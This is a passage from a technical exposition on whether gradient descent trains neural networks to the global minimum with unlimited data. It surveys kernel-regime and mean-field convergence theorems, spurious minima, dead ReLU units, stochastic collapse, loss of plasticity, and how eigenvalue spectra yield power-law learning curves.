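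One way around this is to fix the input weights on a dense grid and train only the output weights, which makes the loss convex in those weights. But Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, point out that the number of neurons must then grow exponentially with the dimension. The main convergence theorems avoid the grid in two ways, which differ in how the network's output scales with width.

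### The kernel regime

Suppose we divide the sum over m neurons by √m instead of m. If each neuron's contribution changes by 1/√m in the right direction, the output changes by m × (1/√m) / √m = 1. In a layer of a million neurons, a change of 0.001 per neuron is enough to change the output by 1. As the width grows, each neuron moves less, and in the limit, called the kernel regime, its features don't change during training.

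To see why training then becomes simple, take N training examples and the loss (1/2N) Σ rᵢ², where rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the residual on example i. Gradient flow changes each parameter θₚ at the rate −(1/N) Σ rᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ. Adding up the effects of all the parameters on the output for example j gives

drⱼ/dt = −(1/N) Σ K(xⱼ, xᵢ) rᵢ, where K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

The first sum runs over the examples i, and the second over the parameters p. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output at x. The equation holds for any network trained this way, but K normally changes as the parameters move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that for fully connected networks of any fixed depth with smooth activations, K tends to a fixed limit as the layers widen, and stays there over any bounded training time. The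 equation then has constant coefficients, and its solution is

r(t) = e^(−Kt/N) r(0)

where K now stands for the N × N table of kernel values. Each eigenvector of this table is a pattern of residuals that shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If K is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, every pattern vanishes and the training loss goes to zero. The smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes.

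If the kernel had a zero eigenvalue, training would never reduce one pattern of errors. For instance, when two identical training inputs have different labels, every update changes both outputs equally, so the difference between their errors never shrinks. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel is positive definite, and so has no zero eigenvalues, for distinct inputs on a sphere, provided the activation is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer.

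On a fixed training set, zero loss means the network has fitted every label, including the noise. If every sample is fresh, the sum over examples becomes an average over the true distribution, and the residual becomes the difference between the network's output and the mean of y given x. There may then be infinitely many eigenvalues with no positive lower bound. If they are all positive, every error pattern still shrinks to zero over time, but no single exponential rate bounds them all.

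### Unlimited data from a simulator

In *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024) used the kernel regime to prove a result close to the limit claim. They considered a simulator that draws a hidden quantity z from a prior and then generates an observation x from it. To approximate the posterior, the distribution of z given x, a network reads x and outputs the parameters of a distribution q over z. It is trained with the log loss −log q(z) on a fresh pair (z, x) from the simulator at each step. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is the KL divergence from the posterior to q, averaged over x. Premise 2 holds because the simulator can generate unlimited samples.

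If q belongs to an exponential family, such as the Gaussians, the loss is strictly convex in the family's natural parameters, so at most one function from x to those parameters minimises it. McNamara and colleagues assume that this function exists and belongs to the function space of the limiting kernel. They prove that for every ε > 0 there is a training time at which a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a loss within ε of the minimum, in the limit of infinite width. They fix the training time first, then make the network wide enough for its kernel to stay near the limit for that long.

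The chosen family may still be misspecified, as it is in one of their test problems. The simulator picks an angle uniformly, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, and returns the resulting point on a circle. The exact posterior is a Gaussian wrapped around the circle. The network outputs a von Mises distribution, which is similar in shape but not identical, so even perfect training leaves a small KL divergence.

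McNamara and colleagues used the same problem to check whether networks of ordinary width behave like infinitely wide ones. They trained networks with 64, 256 and 1,024 hidden neurons and compared each with its linear approximation around the initial weights. The gap in final loss shrank with width and nearly disappeared at 1,024 neurons. In other experiments, their method often beat training on the evidence lower bound, the standard objective for such problems. That objective is generally not convex, and training on it often ended in poor local optima.

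### What frozen features cost

In the kernel regime, the network can only combine the features it had at the start. For a ReLU network that trains just its output weights, Bach and Chizat note that a function of d inputs has a finite norm in the kernel's function space only if it has at least d/2 derivatives. With 100 inputs that means 50 derivatives, so even a single ReLU neuron, which has a corner, doesn't qualify. The network can still approximate such a function, but only with ever larger combinations of its fixed features. (Training all the layers in the kernel regime gives a somewhat larger space, which is also fixed in advance.)

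One experiment compared training both layers of a network with training only the output layer, on data in which only two coordinates matter. Along those two coordinates, the inputs form nine clusters on a three-by-three grid, and each cluster has a random label. The other coordinates are noise. With 1,000 hidden neurons, training both layers gave a lower test error in higher dimensions. Training the input weights lets the network turn its neurons towards the two relevant coordinates, instead of spreading its capacity over all of them as a network with frozen features must.

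None of this contradicts the limit claim, which allows unlimited data and time. But convergence to the global minimum in the kernel regime depends on the network not learning features, so it is a doubtful explanation of why ordinary networks train well.

### The mean-field regime

If we divide by m instead, neurons must move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width to change the output noticeably. In this regime, called the mean-field regime, features change throughout training. As m grows, the distribution of neurons μ follows a definite path called a Wasserstein gradient flow. This is steepest descent on the loss when the size of a change in μ is measured by how far the neurons have to move.

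Chizat and Bach found conditions under which this flow can converge only to a global minimum. Their argument uses a function J(a, w), the rate at which the loss would change if we added a small quantity of neurons with weights (a, w). Adding neurons where J is negative would lower the loss. Each existing neuron moves downhill on J, and J itself changes as the network's output changes.

Because the loss is convex in μ, a distribution is a global minimum exactly when J is zero at the weights of every neuron and is not negative anywhere else. Gradient flow can stop when the slope of J is zero at the weights of every neuron, which is a weaker condition. In the example with inputs −1 and 1, J was zero at the weights of every neuron but negative for a > 0 and w < 0, where there were no neurons.

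The next ingredient is homogeneity. Doubling both a and w multiplies a ReLU neuron's contribution a·max(0, w·x) by four, so J also becomes four times as large. Write a neuron's weights as a length r times a direction η, so that its J is r²J(η). The length then changes at the rate

dr/dt = −2r J(η)

A neuron of nonzero length can be at rest only if J(η) = 0, which is the first half of the condition for a global minimum. A neuron whose direction has negative J keeps getting longer.

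The initial distribution must also contain neurons in every direction. Gradient flow moves directions smoothly, so every region of directions still contains neurons after any finite time. Gaussian initial weights, which are common in practice, satisfy this condition.

Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not a global minimum. Then J is negative in some direction. Choose a level v < 0 that J falls below somewhere, and let S be the set of directions where J ≤ v in the limit. At the edge of S, the downhill direction points inwards, so late in training no neuron leaves S. By then J is also below v/2 everywhere in S. The total squared length of the neurons in S therefore grows exponentially, at a rate of at least 2|v|. It would become infinite, which contradicts the assumption that the flow converges. So the limit must be a global minimum.

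Infinite width matters in this argument because a finite network may have no neurons in S, leaving nothing to grow. In an infinitely wide network, S may initially hold only a tiny share of the neurons, but exponential growth can make any positive share important. If v = −0.1, a millionfold increase takes at most 69 units of time once the growth has started.

The proof applies to squared loss and logistic loss over any suitable data distribution, including the true distribution. Bach and Chizat explain that, as the step size goes to zero, stochastic gradient descent with fresh samples follows the same flow, so the theorem applies directly under premise 2.

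### When the limit exists

The theorem applies only if the flow converges, in which case its limit is a global minimum. Chizat and Bach do not expect the flow to stay bounded without converging, but they could not rule this out. They also need a technical condition to ensure that J slopes at the edge of S. This condition holds for sufficiently smooth functions but is generally hard to check.

The assumption that the flow converges fails when the best solution requires infinite weights. Suppose the true probability of "yes" jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at some input. A network with finite total squared weight is continuous, so it can approach this function but never equal it. No distribution of neurons is then a global minimum. The theorem implies that the flow can converge only to a global minimum, so here it can't converge at all. The loss might still approach its lowest possible value, but the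 theorem doesn't show whether it does.

Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks*, covers such cases. He also uses standard ReLU neurons, whereas Chizat and Bach had to change how the weights enter because the ReLU has a corner. He proves that the population loss tends to the lowest value any predictor could reach if and only if the function J converges to a single limit. The neurons themselves need not converge. J always converges along some sequence of times, but nobody has proved that different sequences always give the same limit. The proof also requires a smoothly spread data distribution and another version of the slope condition, which Wojtowytsch verifies for two-dimensional inputs but finds may fail in some cases with eight or more dimensions.

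Adding random noise to the updates gives convergence without this assumption, but changes the loss being minimised. Wojtowytsch cites a proof that a mean-field network with Gaussian noise converges to the minimum of a regularised loss. Convergence is exponential if there is enough noise, but this guarantee no longer applies when the noise is small enough for the result to be close to the minimum of the original loss. The noise in real stochastic gradient descent also differs from the noise in the proof because its size and direction depend on the weights.

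Even when the flow converges, the mean-field theorem gives no rate. Bach and Chizat report that they can't bound the training time, and that their estimates of how many neurons are needed to stay near the infinite-width flow grow exponentially with training time.

| | Kernel regime | Mean-field regime |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over neurons divided by | √m | m |
| Movement of each neuron as m grows | shrinks to zero | does not shrink |
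| Convergence | follows if the kernel is positive definite | is an assumption of the main theorem |
| Depth in the theorems above | any fixed number of layers | one hidden layer |

Deep networks are difficult to analyze in the mean-field regime because neurons in successive layers share connections. The output is then no longer an average of independent contributions, so it isn't linear in the distribution of neurons.

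### GELU activations and a single attention layer

Current language models often use activations such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner but are not homogeneous. SiLU, for example, is x/(1 + e^(−x)), and doubling its input from 1 to 2 multiplies its output by 2.41. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) extended the mean-field theorem to such activations in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*.

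They replace the set S with a more general "escape region" of weights. Suppose the distribution of neurons stays close to some non-optimal distribution. Then J stays below some fixed negative value −η for every neuron that starts in an escape region for that distribution. The output weights enter J linearly, so the squared length of each such neuron's output weights grows by at least 2η per unit of time. Since the initial distribution covers all weights, some neurons are always in the region. The average squared weight therefore grows without limit, so the flow can't converge to the non-optimal distribution. The remaining step is to prove that every non-optimal distribution has an escape region.

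Petit and colleagues construct these regions in several ways. One uses the fact that GELU and SiLU are close to ReLU for inputs of large magnitude. Doubling SiLU's input from 10 to 20 multiplies the output by 2.0001, so for large enough weights the homogeneity argument nearly works, and they show that neurons stay in the region despite the small errors. This construction requires inputs with a continuous density, so it doesn't apply to finite datasets or text.

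Another construction allows discrete inputs. It follows neurons near a stable low point of J as their output weights grow. It assumes a non-degeneracy condition, meaning that a certain function derived from J has a properly curved peak for every non-optimal distribution. Petit and colleagues also corrected the 2018 proof for bounded activations such as the sigmoid by adding an assumption.

The same method covers one attention layer with many heads, where each head takes its own weighted average of the input tokens. The heads play the role of neurons. For a context x₁, …, xₙ, a head computes

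V · Σ sᵢ xᵢ, where sᵢ is proportional to exp(xᵢ·A xₙ)

and the layer averages the results over its heads. The output is linear in the distribution of heads, and each head is linear in V, so the escape argument applies. The loss can be log loss over several classes, as in next-token prediction. With the non-degeneracy condition and a suitable initial distribution, any limit of the flow is a global minimum for the layer.

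The model analysed is still far from a transformer. It has a fixed context length and no feed-forward layers, residual connections or normalisation. The matrix A is trained directly, whereas transformers usually build it as a product of two smaller matrices, which would make the problem less convex. The analysis also assumes, without proof, that the flow converges.

When that assumption holds, the result also applies to finite models. For every ε > 0, there is some width beyond which gradient flow ends with a loss within ε of the infinite-width minimum. The theorem gives no estimate of that width, so practitioners can't use it to choose the number of heads or neurons.

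### How much width was enough in experiments

Experiments suggest that the necessary width can be moderate. Bach and Chizat trained student networks to match the outputs of a teacher network. All the networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with four neurons in the teacher and 5, 20, 100 or 1,000 in each student. The students received fresh two-dimensional Gaussian inputs at every step, so they were trained on the population loss.

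The student with five neurons failed to reach the global minimum, even though four neurons are enough to represent the teacher exactly. The students with 20 or more neurons succeeded. In the run with 1,000 neurons, all the learned neurons converged to the teacher's directions, which is consistent with the mean-field theorem. Bach and Chizat regard explaining the success with 20 neurons as an open problem, since a theorem about infinitely many neurons doesn't explain it.

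In a larger experiment, the inputs had 100 dimensions and the teacher had ten neurons. Each student trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 100 fresh examples, a million examples in all. Bach and Chizat ran 30 random repetitions at each width and counted a run as successful if its expected squared error fell below 0.001. The success rate rose quickly towards 1 as the number of neurons in the student increased beyond ten.

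These results are good evidence that extra width helps gradient descent find a solution that already exists in a smaller network. But the teacher's outputs contained no noise, its neurons pointed in random directions, and the inputs were Gaussian. Such a target is favourable because each teacher neuron gives the student a separate signal to follow. The success rate might be very different for a target without such partial signals.

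### Infinite width compared with polynomial width

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) shows that an infinitely wide network cannot learn things that no network of reasonable size could compute, at least for a Bayesian learner in the mean-field regime. If it could, we could infer little about real networks from convergence in the limit.

Vaintrob and Hänni study networks with a fixed number of layers and a bounded activation, whose inputs are strings of d bits, all equally likely. The learner starts from random Gaussian weights and reweights each setting of the weights according to its squared error on the training examples. They prove that, at infinite width, this learner can reach vanishing error from a number of examples polynomial in d if and only if some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the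 target with vanishing error. The learner also succeeds at some polynomial width in exactly the same cases.

The proof measures how rarely a random network fits the target. If the probability of a fit falls like e^(−Ns), where N is the number of neurons, then s is the target's reduced entropy in nats per neuron. Every target has a finite reduced entropy, because a network with about 2^d neurons can memorise every input. The learner can learn a target from polynomially many examples if and only if s grows at most polynomially with d.

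Vaintrob and Hänni clone a small network to show that its existence implies a low s. They replace each of its W neurons with a large group of neurons that have nearly the same weights. The penalty for placing each copy close to its original depends on W and d but not on the number of copies, so the penalty per neuron stays polynomial however wide the network becomes.

Conversely, a finite network can approximate an infinitely wide one by sampling its neurons. Suppose an infinite layer's output is an average of contributions that lie between −1 and 1. By a standard probability bound, a random sample of about 14,000 neurons can match that average to within 0.1 on all 2^100 possible inputs of 100 bits at once. Learned deep networks are harder to approximate, because training determines the distribution of neurons and errors can build up from layer to layer. Vaintrob and Hänni keep the few directions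 in which the data strongly affect the neurons, replace the rest with fresh random noise, and prove that this hardly changes the output on any input.

The equivalence depends on the mean-field scaling. A parity function computes whether an odd number of chosen input bits are 1. Small networks can compute parity functions, so the mean-field Bayesian learner can learn them from polynomially many examples. Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs that learners in the kernel regime need more than polynomially many. Two infinitely wide networks can therefore need vastly different amounts of data because their outputs and weights scale differently.

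However, this theorem concerns Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. It bounds the number of examples needed, but not the computation needed to find the reweighted distribution. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that practical training algorithms find it. For example, a polynomial number of examples may determine a parity function almost perfectly while gradient descent still fails to find it in any feasible time.

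## Local minima, dead units and other stopping points in finite networks

The mean-field theorem assumes infinite width. A finite network may have no neurons in the regions of parameter space where they would lower the loss, and gradient descent can then stop above the global minimum. The limit claim lets the network grow without bound, so it fails only if the excess loss where training stops stays above some fixed positive level as the network gets larger.

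### Spurious minima with unlimited data

A local minimum is spurious if its loss is above the global minimum. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for such points in a setting that should be easy. A teacher network adds up the outputs of k ReLU neurons, max(0, v·x), whose weight vectors v are perpendicular unit vectors. A student network of the same form, with n neurons, learns to match the teacher on Gaussian inputs. Neither network has biases or adjustable output weights. The expected squared error then has an exact formula, so gradient descent could follow the population loss without sampling noise. Any student with n ≥ k can represent the teacher exactly, so the global minimum is zero.

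For each combination of k and n up to 20, gradient descent ran from 1,000 random starting points. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious minimum.

| Neurons in the teacher | Student of the same size | Student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

No run with two or more extra neurons got stuck. But the experiments only went up to 20 neurons, and the failure rate with one extra neuron was still rising steeply, so avoiding failure with larger teachers may take more than two.

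The trapped students still approximated the teacher fairly well. With 20 neurons in both networks, their average loss was 0.033, about 1 per cent of the best constant prediction's loss of 3.4. In the smallest trapped student, which had six neurons, five each point almost exactly at a different teacher neuron. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, and the other five lean slightly towards that teacher neuron to compensate. The sixth would have to turn round to match it, but every small turn raises the loss.

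A computer never reaches a minimum exactly, so Safran and Shamir proved that one had to be nearby. At the end of a run, they checked that the slope was almost zero, that the loss curved upwards in every direction, and that this curvature couldn't change quickly. These facts imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the final point than at the point itself, so a local minimum must lie inside. For the six-neuron student, the sphere had a radius of about 10⁻⁷. The result also holds for inputs of any higher dimension. In high dimensions, it covers nearly all randomly drawn teachers of these sizes too, because random vectors there are almost at right angles to each other.

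Extra neurons help because they let the student's weights move in new directions. If two half-sized copies replace one neuron, the output stays the same, but the copies can turn in opposite directions, which may lower the loss. If it does, the old minimum has become a saddle point. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding a few neurons turns several infinite families of spurious minima into saddle points, and that a single neuron is enough for one of these families.

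### How a ReLU unit dies

No neuron in those experiments could switch off permanently, because w·x is positive for half of all Gaussian inputs. Biases make this possible. Consider a single neuron with an output bias c,

f(x) = a·max(0, wx + b) + c

where the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and the target is y = x. The setting a = w = 1, b = c = 0 is exact. Suppose that training starts instead at w = 1 and b = −2. The input to the ReLU is then x − 2, which is negative for every x. For squared error, the gradients are

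∂L/∂w = E[2(f − y)·a·x·s]

∂L/∂b = E[2(f − y)·a·s]

∂L/∂a = E[2(f − y)·max(0, wx + b)]

where s is 1 if wx + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. All three are exactly zero on every sample. Only c can learn. It moves to the average target, ½, and the loss stops falling at 1/12, or 0.083. More data can't revive the neuron, and neither can gradient noise, because no sample produces a gradient for it.

A working neuron can also die during training. At a = w = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the prediction is too high by 0.5 everywhere. One step of size 1.2 on the population loss moves w to 0.4 and b to −0.7. The input to the ReLU is then at most −0.3, so the neuron is dead. A step of size 0.1 would have left it working.

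### The probability of missing the global minimum

In a deeper network, a dead neuron can recover if training changes the neurons that feed it. But if a whole layer is dead, no gradient reaches the layers below, and the network gives the same output for every input. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) uses this to prove a theorem about fully connected networks of any depth and width whose activation is constant over some interval, as a ReLU is for negative inputs. If the weights and biases start at random values and the best prediction depends on the input, there is a positive probability that the population loss never approaches the lowest value the network could achieve. This holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and for Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, regardless of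 the step sizes or the amount of fresh data used in training.

The probability that a layer starts dead is positive but can be tiny. For any given input, each neuron in a layer is equally likely to start on the positive or the negative side, so a layer of m neurons starts dead with probability at most 2^(−m). In a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the probability that at least one layer starts dead is below 10⁻²⁸.

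Do and colleagues also prove that the probability of failure tends to 1 as the depth grows, if the width stays bounded or grows extremely slowly. This is because a ReLU layer that receives the outputs of another ReLU layer is dead if all its weights and biases are negative. With two neurons per layer, there are six of these numbers, and the probability that all are negative is 1/64. A network with 45 such layers is more likely than not to contain a dead one, though nobody builds networks this narrow and deep.

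Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a target that no such network represents exactly. They prove that the probability of missing the global minimum of the population loss tends to 1 as the width grows. One dead neuron is enough to miss it, because it reduces a network of width m to one of width m − 1, which has a higher minimum loss. The probability grows with width because a wider network has more neurons that might start dead.

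The width needed to make a dead neuron likely depends strongly on the number of inputs. Suppose the inputs fill the cube [−1, 1]^d and that weights and biases start with the same normal distribution. A neuron is dead if its bias is below minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. With one input, the probability of this is 1/4, so a layer of ten neurons contains a dead one 94 per cent of the time. With ten inputs, the probability is at most 0.000014, and a layer needs at least 50,000 neurons to have an even chance of containing a dead one. With 100 inputs, the probability is below 10⁻⁸⁹. Real data don't fill the whole cube, which makes dead neurons more common than these figures suggest, but the width needed to approach the theorem's limit can still far exceed any practical width.

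*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves a similar result for deep ReLU networks that can't fit the training set perfectly. The probability that training fails to reach a global minimum approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first layer widens or the depth grows.

These theorems refute premise 4 if it means that a finite network reaches its own global minimum, but they don't refute the limit claim. In the example with one input, a network with 1,000 neurons trains as if it had about 750. As the network grows, this effective number grows too, and the lowest loss achievable with that many neurons still tends to the optimum. Jentzen and Riekert stress that training may find local minima whose loss approaches the optimum as width grows, and they cite proofs of this for simplified cases, such as networks with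 a single input that train only their biases.

### How gradient noise can remove neurons

Training can't leave certain sets of parameter values, such as those in which a neuron is dead. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls a set invariant if SGD, once inside it, stays there for every step size and every choice of examples. If a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU, GELU and SiLU are, then all the gradients for that neuron are zero too. Duplicated neurons are also trapped. Two neurons in a layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical, as the two Gaussian components with the same starting point did.

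A random starting point almost never lies exactly in such a set, but gradient noise can pull training towards one. Near the set, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it, so each step acts like multiplying that distance by a random factor. For example, if each step multiplies a neuron's weights by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, the average factor is 1.05, so the average size grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the weights by 0.9, so after 100 steps they have typically shrunk to about 0.5% of their original size.

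For a single parameter θ with an invariant set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues prove that the set attracts training if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

Here L″ is the curvature of the loss, and D measures the gradient noise, which is proportional to the step size divided by the number of examples per step. The condition can hold even if L″(0) is negative, so strong enough noise can keep training at a saddle point, or even a local maximum, that noiseless gradient descent would leave.

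Unlimited data don't remove this noise, because each step still uses only a few examples. In a simplified model of a linear student network, Chen and colleagues find that the student never learns a component of the target whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where η is the step size and ζ is the amplitude of the noise. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, this threshold is 0.05.

Smaller steps lower this threshold, but recovery is slow. For a component with s = 0.03, the learned strength typically shrinks at a rate of 0.04 per unit of training time (step size multiplied by number of steps) when η = 0.1, and grows at a rate of 0.05 when η = 0.01. Undoing the effect of 10,000 steps at the larger size therefore takes about 80,000 steps at the smaller one. If the step size falls to zero slowly enough, training in this model should eventually learn every component.

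Chen and colleagues also looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with GELU activations. After training, many layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons, and larger step sizes usually left fewer distinct ones. The number of examples per step had a more complicated effect than the formula implies. Both networks trained on a fixed set of images, and a longer period of large steps improved their accuracy on new images, probably because a simpler network overfits less. With unlimited data there is no overfitting to prevent, so having fewer distinct neurons would only reduce what the network could represent.

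### Loss of plasticity on changing data

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks drawn from the ImageNet collection of photographs and from reinforcement learning. With standard training methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. This happened across a wide range of networks and learning algorithms. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes a version of the ImageNet experiment with thousands of tasks.

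The limit claim assumes that the data source never changes, so these experiments don't test it directly. But they show that the weights left by earlier training can be a much worse starting point than random ones. A network trained first on a changing source and then on unlimited data from a fixed one might therefore end with a higher loss than a fresh network of the same size.

*SingularClip* (2026) reviews several causes of slower learning, including growth in the share of inactive neurons during training. Another cause is normalisation, which rescales the activity in a layer to a standard size. Multiplying the weights by a constant c then leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by c. Because the weights are also c times larger, a step changes their direction by only 1/c² as much. Ordinary training steps make these weights grow, so the network learns ever more slowly. The network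 therefore falls behind a changing source, though the slowdown may do little harm when the source is unchanging, since convergence then requires shrinking steps anyway.

The remedies address different causes. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, and some methods reset inactive neurons. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduced the problem by replacing ReLU with CReLU, which outputs both max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so one of the two is active whenever z is not zero. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, which suggests that nonlinear activations are part of the cause. Linear networks can't replace nonlinear ones, though, because they can represent only linear functions. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*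 (2025) reports that combinations of methods work best, such as a penalty on large weights together with layer normalisation, which suggests that several causes operate at once.

### Why these failures seem rare in practice

The usual reply is that modern networks rarely get stuck in these ways, because standard design choices remove the conditions the proofs rely on.

- **Initialisation.** Jentzen and Riekert's theorem assumes random biases. If the biases start at zero and the inputs fill a region around zero, every first-layer neuron is active for some input.
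- **Normalisation.** Layer normalisation shifts the inputs to a layer's neurons so that they average zero for each example. Unless all of them are equal, some neuron then has a positive input, so the layer can't start completely dead. Training can later undo this by learning large negative shifts.
- **Residual connections.** These add a layer's input to its output, so a dead layer still passes signals forwards and gradients backwards. The network loses the use of one layer but can still respond to its input. The theorem about dead layers covers only networks without such connections.
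- **Smooth activations.** GELU isn't constant on any interval, so its gradient is not exactly zero across a whole range of inputs. The slope can still be very small, about −0.000007 at an input of −5, so recovery may take a long time.

The reply has the strongest direct evidence for width, which Safran and Shamir varied while holding everything else fixed. The evidence on normalisation is mostly about plasticity and doesn't show that normalisation removes spurious minima. Chen and colleagues point out that residual connections make the conditions for an invariant set stricter. They believe this explains why the share of distinct neurons in ResNet-18 rises and falls from layer to layer, but they did not test this separately.

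The losses of large models follow smooth scaling curves, which is indirect evidence that bad traps are rare, since frequent ones would make the losses erratic. But the curves could look just as smooth if every run stopped a similar distance above the global minimum.

### What remains unproved

Jentzen and Riekert prove that wherever the gradient is zero, the loss is no higher than that of the best constant prediction. When the rest of the network is fixed, the loss is convex in the last layer's weights and biases, so if their gradient is zero, no other values would give a lower loss. Those other values include zero weights with biases that output the best constant. The same argument works for log loss. For a language model, the best constant prediction gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of context. This guarantee is weak, because almost everything a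 language model learns lowers its loss below that level.

Stronger guarantees for finite networks usually require more parameters than data. The kernel argument, for example, requires all the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel to stay positive. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023), in *On non-approximability of zero loss global L² minimizers by gradient descent*, show that this is possible only if the number of parameters is at least the number of training examples times the number of outputs. A model with a billion parameters and 50,000 outputs could meet this condition for at most 20,000 examples, and no finite network can meet it with unlimited data. This rules out one way of proving convergence, but it doesn't show that training fails.

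Proving the limit claim requires showing that the excess loss at the end of training tends to zero as the network grows. Ji and colleagues proved this for networks with a single hidden layer, with early stopping and impractically large widths. It is an open question for deep networks of realistic width. Even a proof that training eventually escapes every trap wouldn't settle premise 5, because gradient descent can spend an infeasibly long time near a very flat saddle point, as it does for some parity functions.

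## Inductive bias as speed of learning

Training can be heading for the global minimum and still be far from it after any number of steps that someone could afford. How far it gets depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some functions over others that the data do not rule out, or reach some sooner. On a finite dataset, many functions fit equally well and the bias selects among them. With unlimited data, and if premises 1 to 4 hold, only the true distribution minimises the population loss, so the bias can't change where training ends. But it does determine which parts of the true distribution the model learns first and how long the others take, and therefore which model one has after any finite number of steps. (It also determines the model's answers to inputs that never occur.)

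### Each part of the error has its own speed

In the kernel regime, the network's error is a sum of components, one for each eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, and gradient flow shrinks each component independently. After training time t, the component with eigenvalue λ is e^(−λt) times its original size.

| Eigenvalue λ | Time to halve | Share left at t = 100 | Share left at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
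| 1 | 0.69 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

By t = 100 the model has learned all of the first of these components, 63 per cent of the second and 1 per cent of the third. More data would not change these numbers, because they are calculated on the assumption that training follows the population loss.

A finite dataset separately limits how much can be learned. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) considers eigenvalues that fall as k^(−ν) and finds that, with P samples, roughly 1/(1 + (P/k)^ν) of component k remains unlearned even after endless training. With ν = 1.5 and 1,000 samples, that is 0.1 per cent of the 10th component but 99.9 per cent of the 100,000th. Unlimited data makes every component learnable, but those with small eigenvalues are still learned slowly.

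### From eigenvalues to a power law

Suppose that λᵢ = i^(−a) and that component i starts with a squared error of i^(−b), where b > 1 so that the total is finite. The loss after time t is then

L(t) = Σ i^(−b) e^(−2λᵢt)

with a 2 in the exponent because the error is squared. A component has nearly vanished when 2λᵢt is well above 1, and has hardly changed when it is well below 1. The boundary lies at about i* = (2t)^(1/a). Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the components beyond it, whose squared errors add up to about i*^(−(b−1))/(b−1). Substituting for i* gives

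L(t) ∝ t^(−(b−1)/a)

With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent is 0.25, so halving the loss takes 16 times as long and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as long. The loss tends to zero, as the limit claim requires, but each further improvement takes far longer than the one before.

*Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021) derives a power law from the same two assumptions and verifies them for some kinds of network training. According to *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026), such eigenvalues are common in real data.

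*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses eigenvalues that fall as i^(−(1+α)) to explain how loss depends on dataset size D. When training runs to convergence, the loss falls as D^(−α), and α is smaller for data that vary in more dimensions. In the paper's linear model, the squared error falls with i at the same rate as the eigenvalues, so a = b = 1 + α. The formula above then gives a loss that falls with training time as t^(−α/(1+α)). If α = 0.25, halving the loss takes 16 times as many examples or, with unlimited examples, 32 times as much training time.

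*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) uses a solvable model to compare networks that learn features with networks in the kernel regime. Feature learning lowers the loss on easy targets without changing the exponent. It lowers the loss and also improves the exponent on hard targets, whose error lies mostly in components with small eigenvalues.

Feature learning can make the order of learning even more pronounced. In a network with two linear layers, the output is linear in the input, but the loss is not convex in the weights. For suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, the strength θ with which the network has learned each feature follows

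dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

where λ is the correct strength. Growth is slow at first because θ multiplies the right-hand side. Suppose that two features have correct strengths of 1 and 0.1 and both start at 0.001. At t = 14 the network has learned 99.9 per cent of the stronger feature and 4 per cent of the weaker one, which doesn't reach half its correct strength until t = 46. The loss therefore falls in steps separated by plateaus. Someone watching it during a plateau could easily conclude that training had finished.

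### Rare outcomes

A softmax table has nearly the same equation. Let p be the true probability of a rare outcome and q the model's, and suppose the table has already learned the relative frequencies of all the other outcomes. Gradient flow raises the logit at the rate p − q, so to a good approximation

dq/dt = q(p − q)

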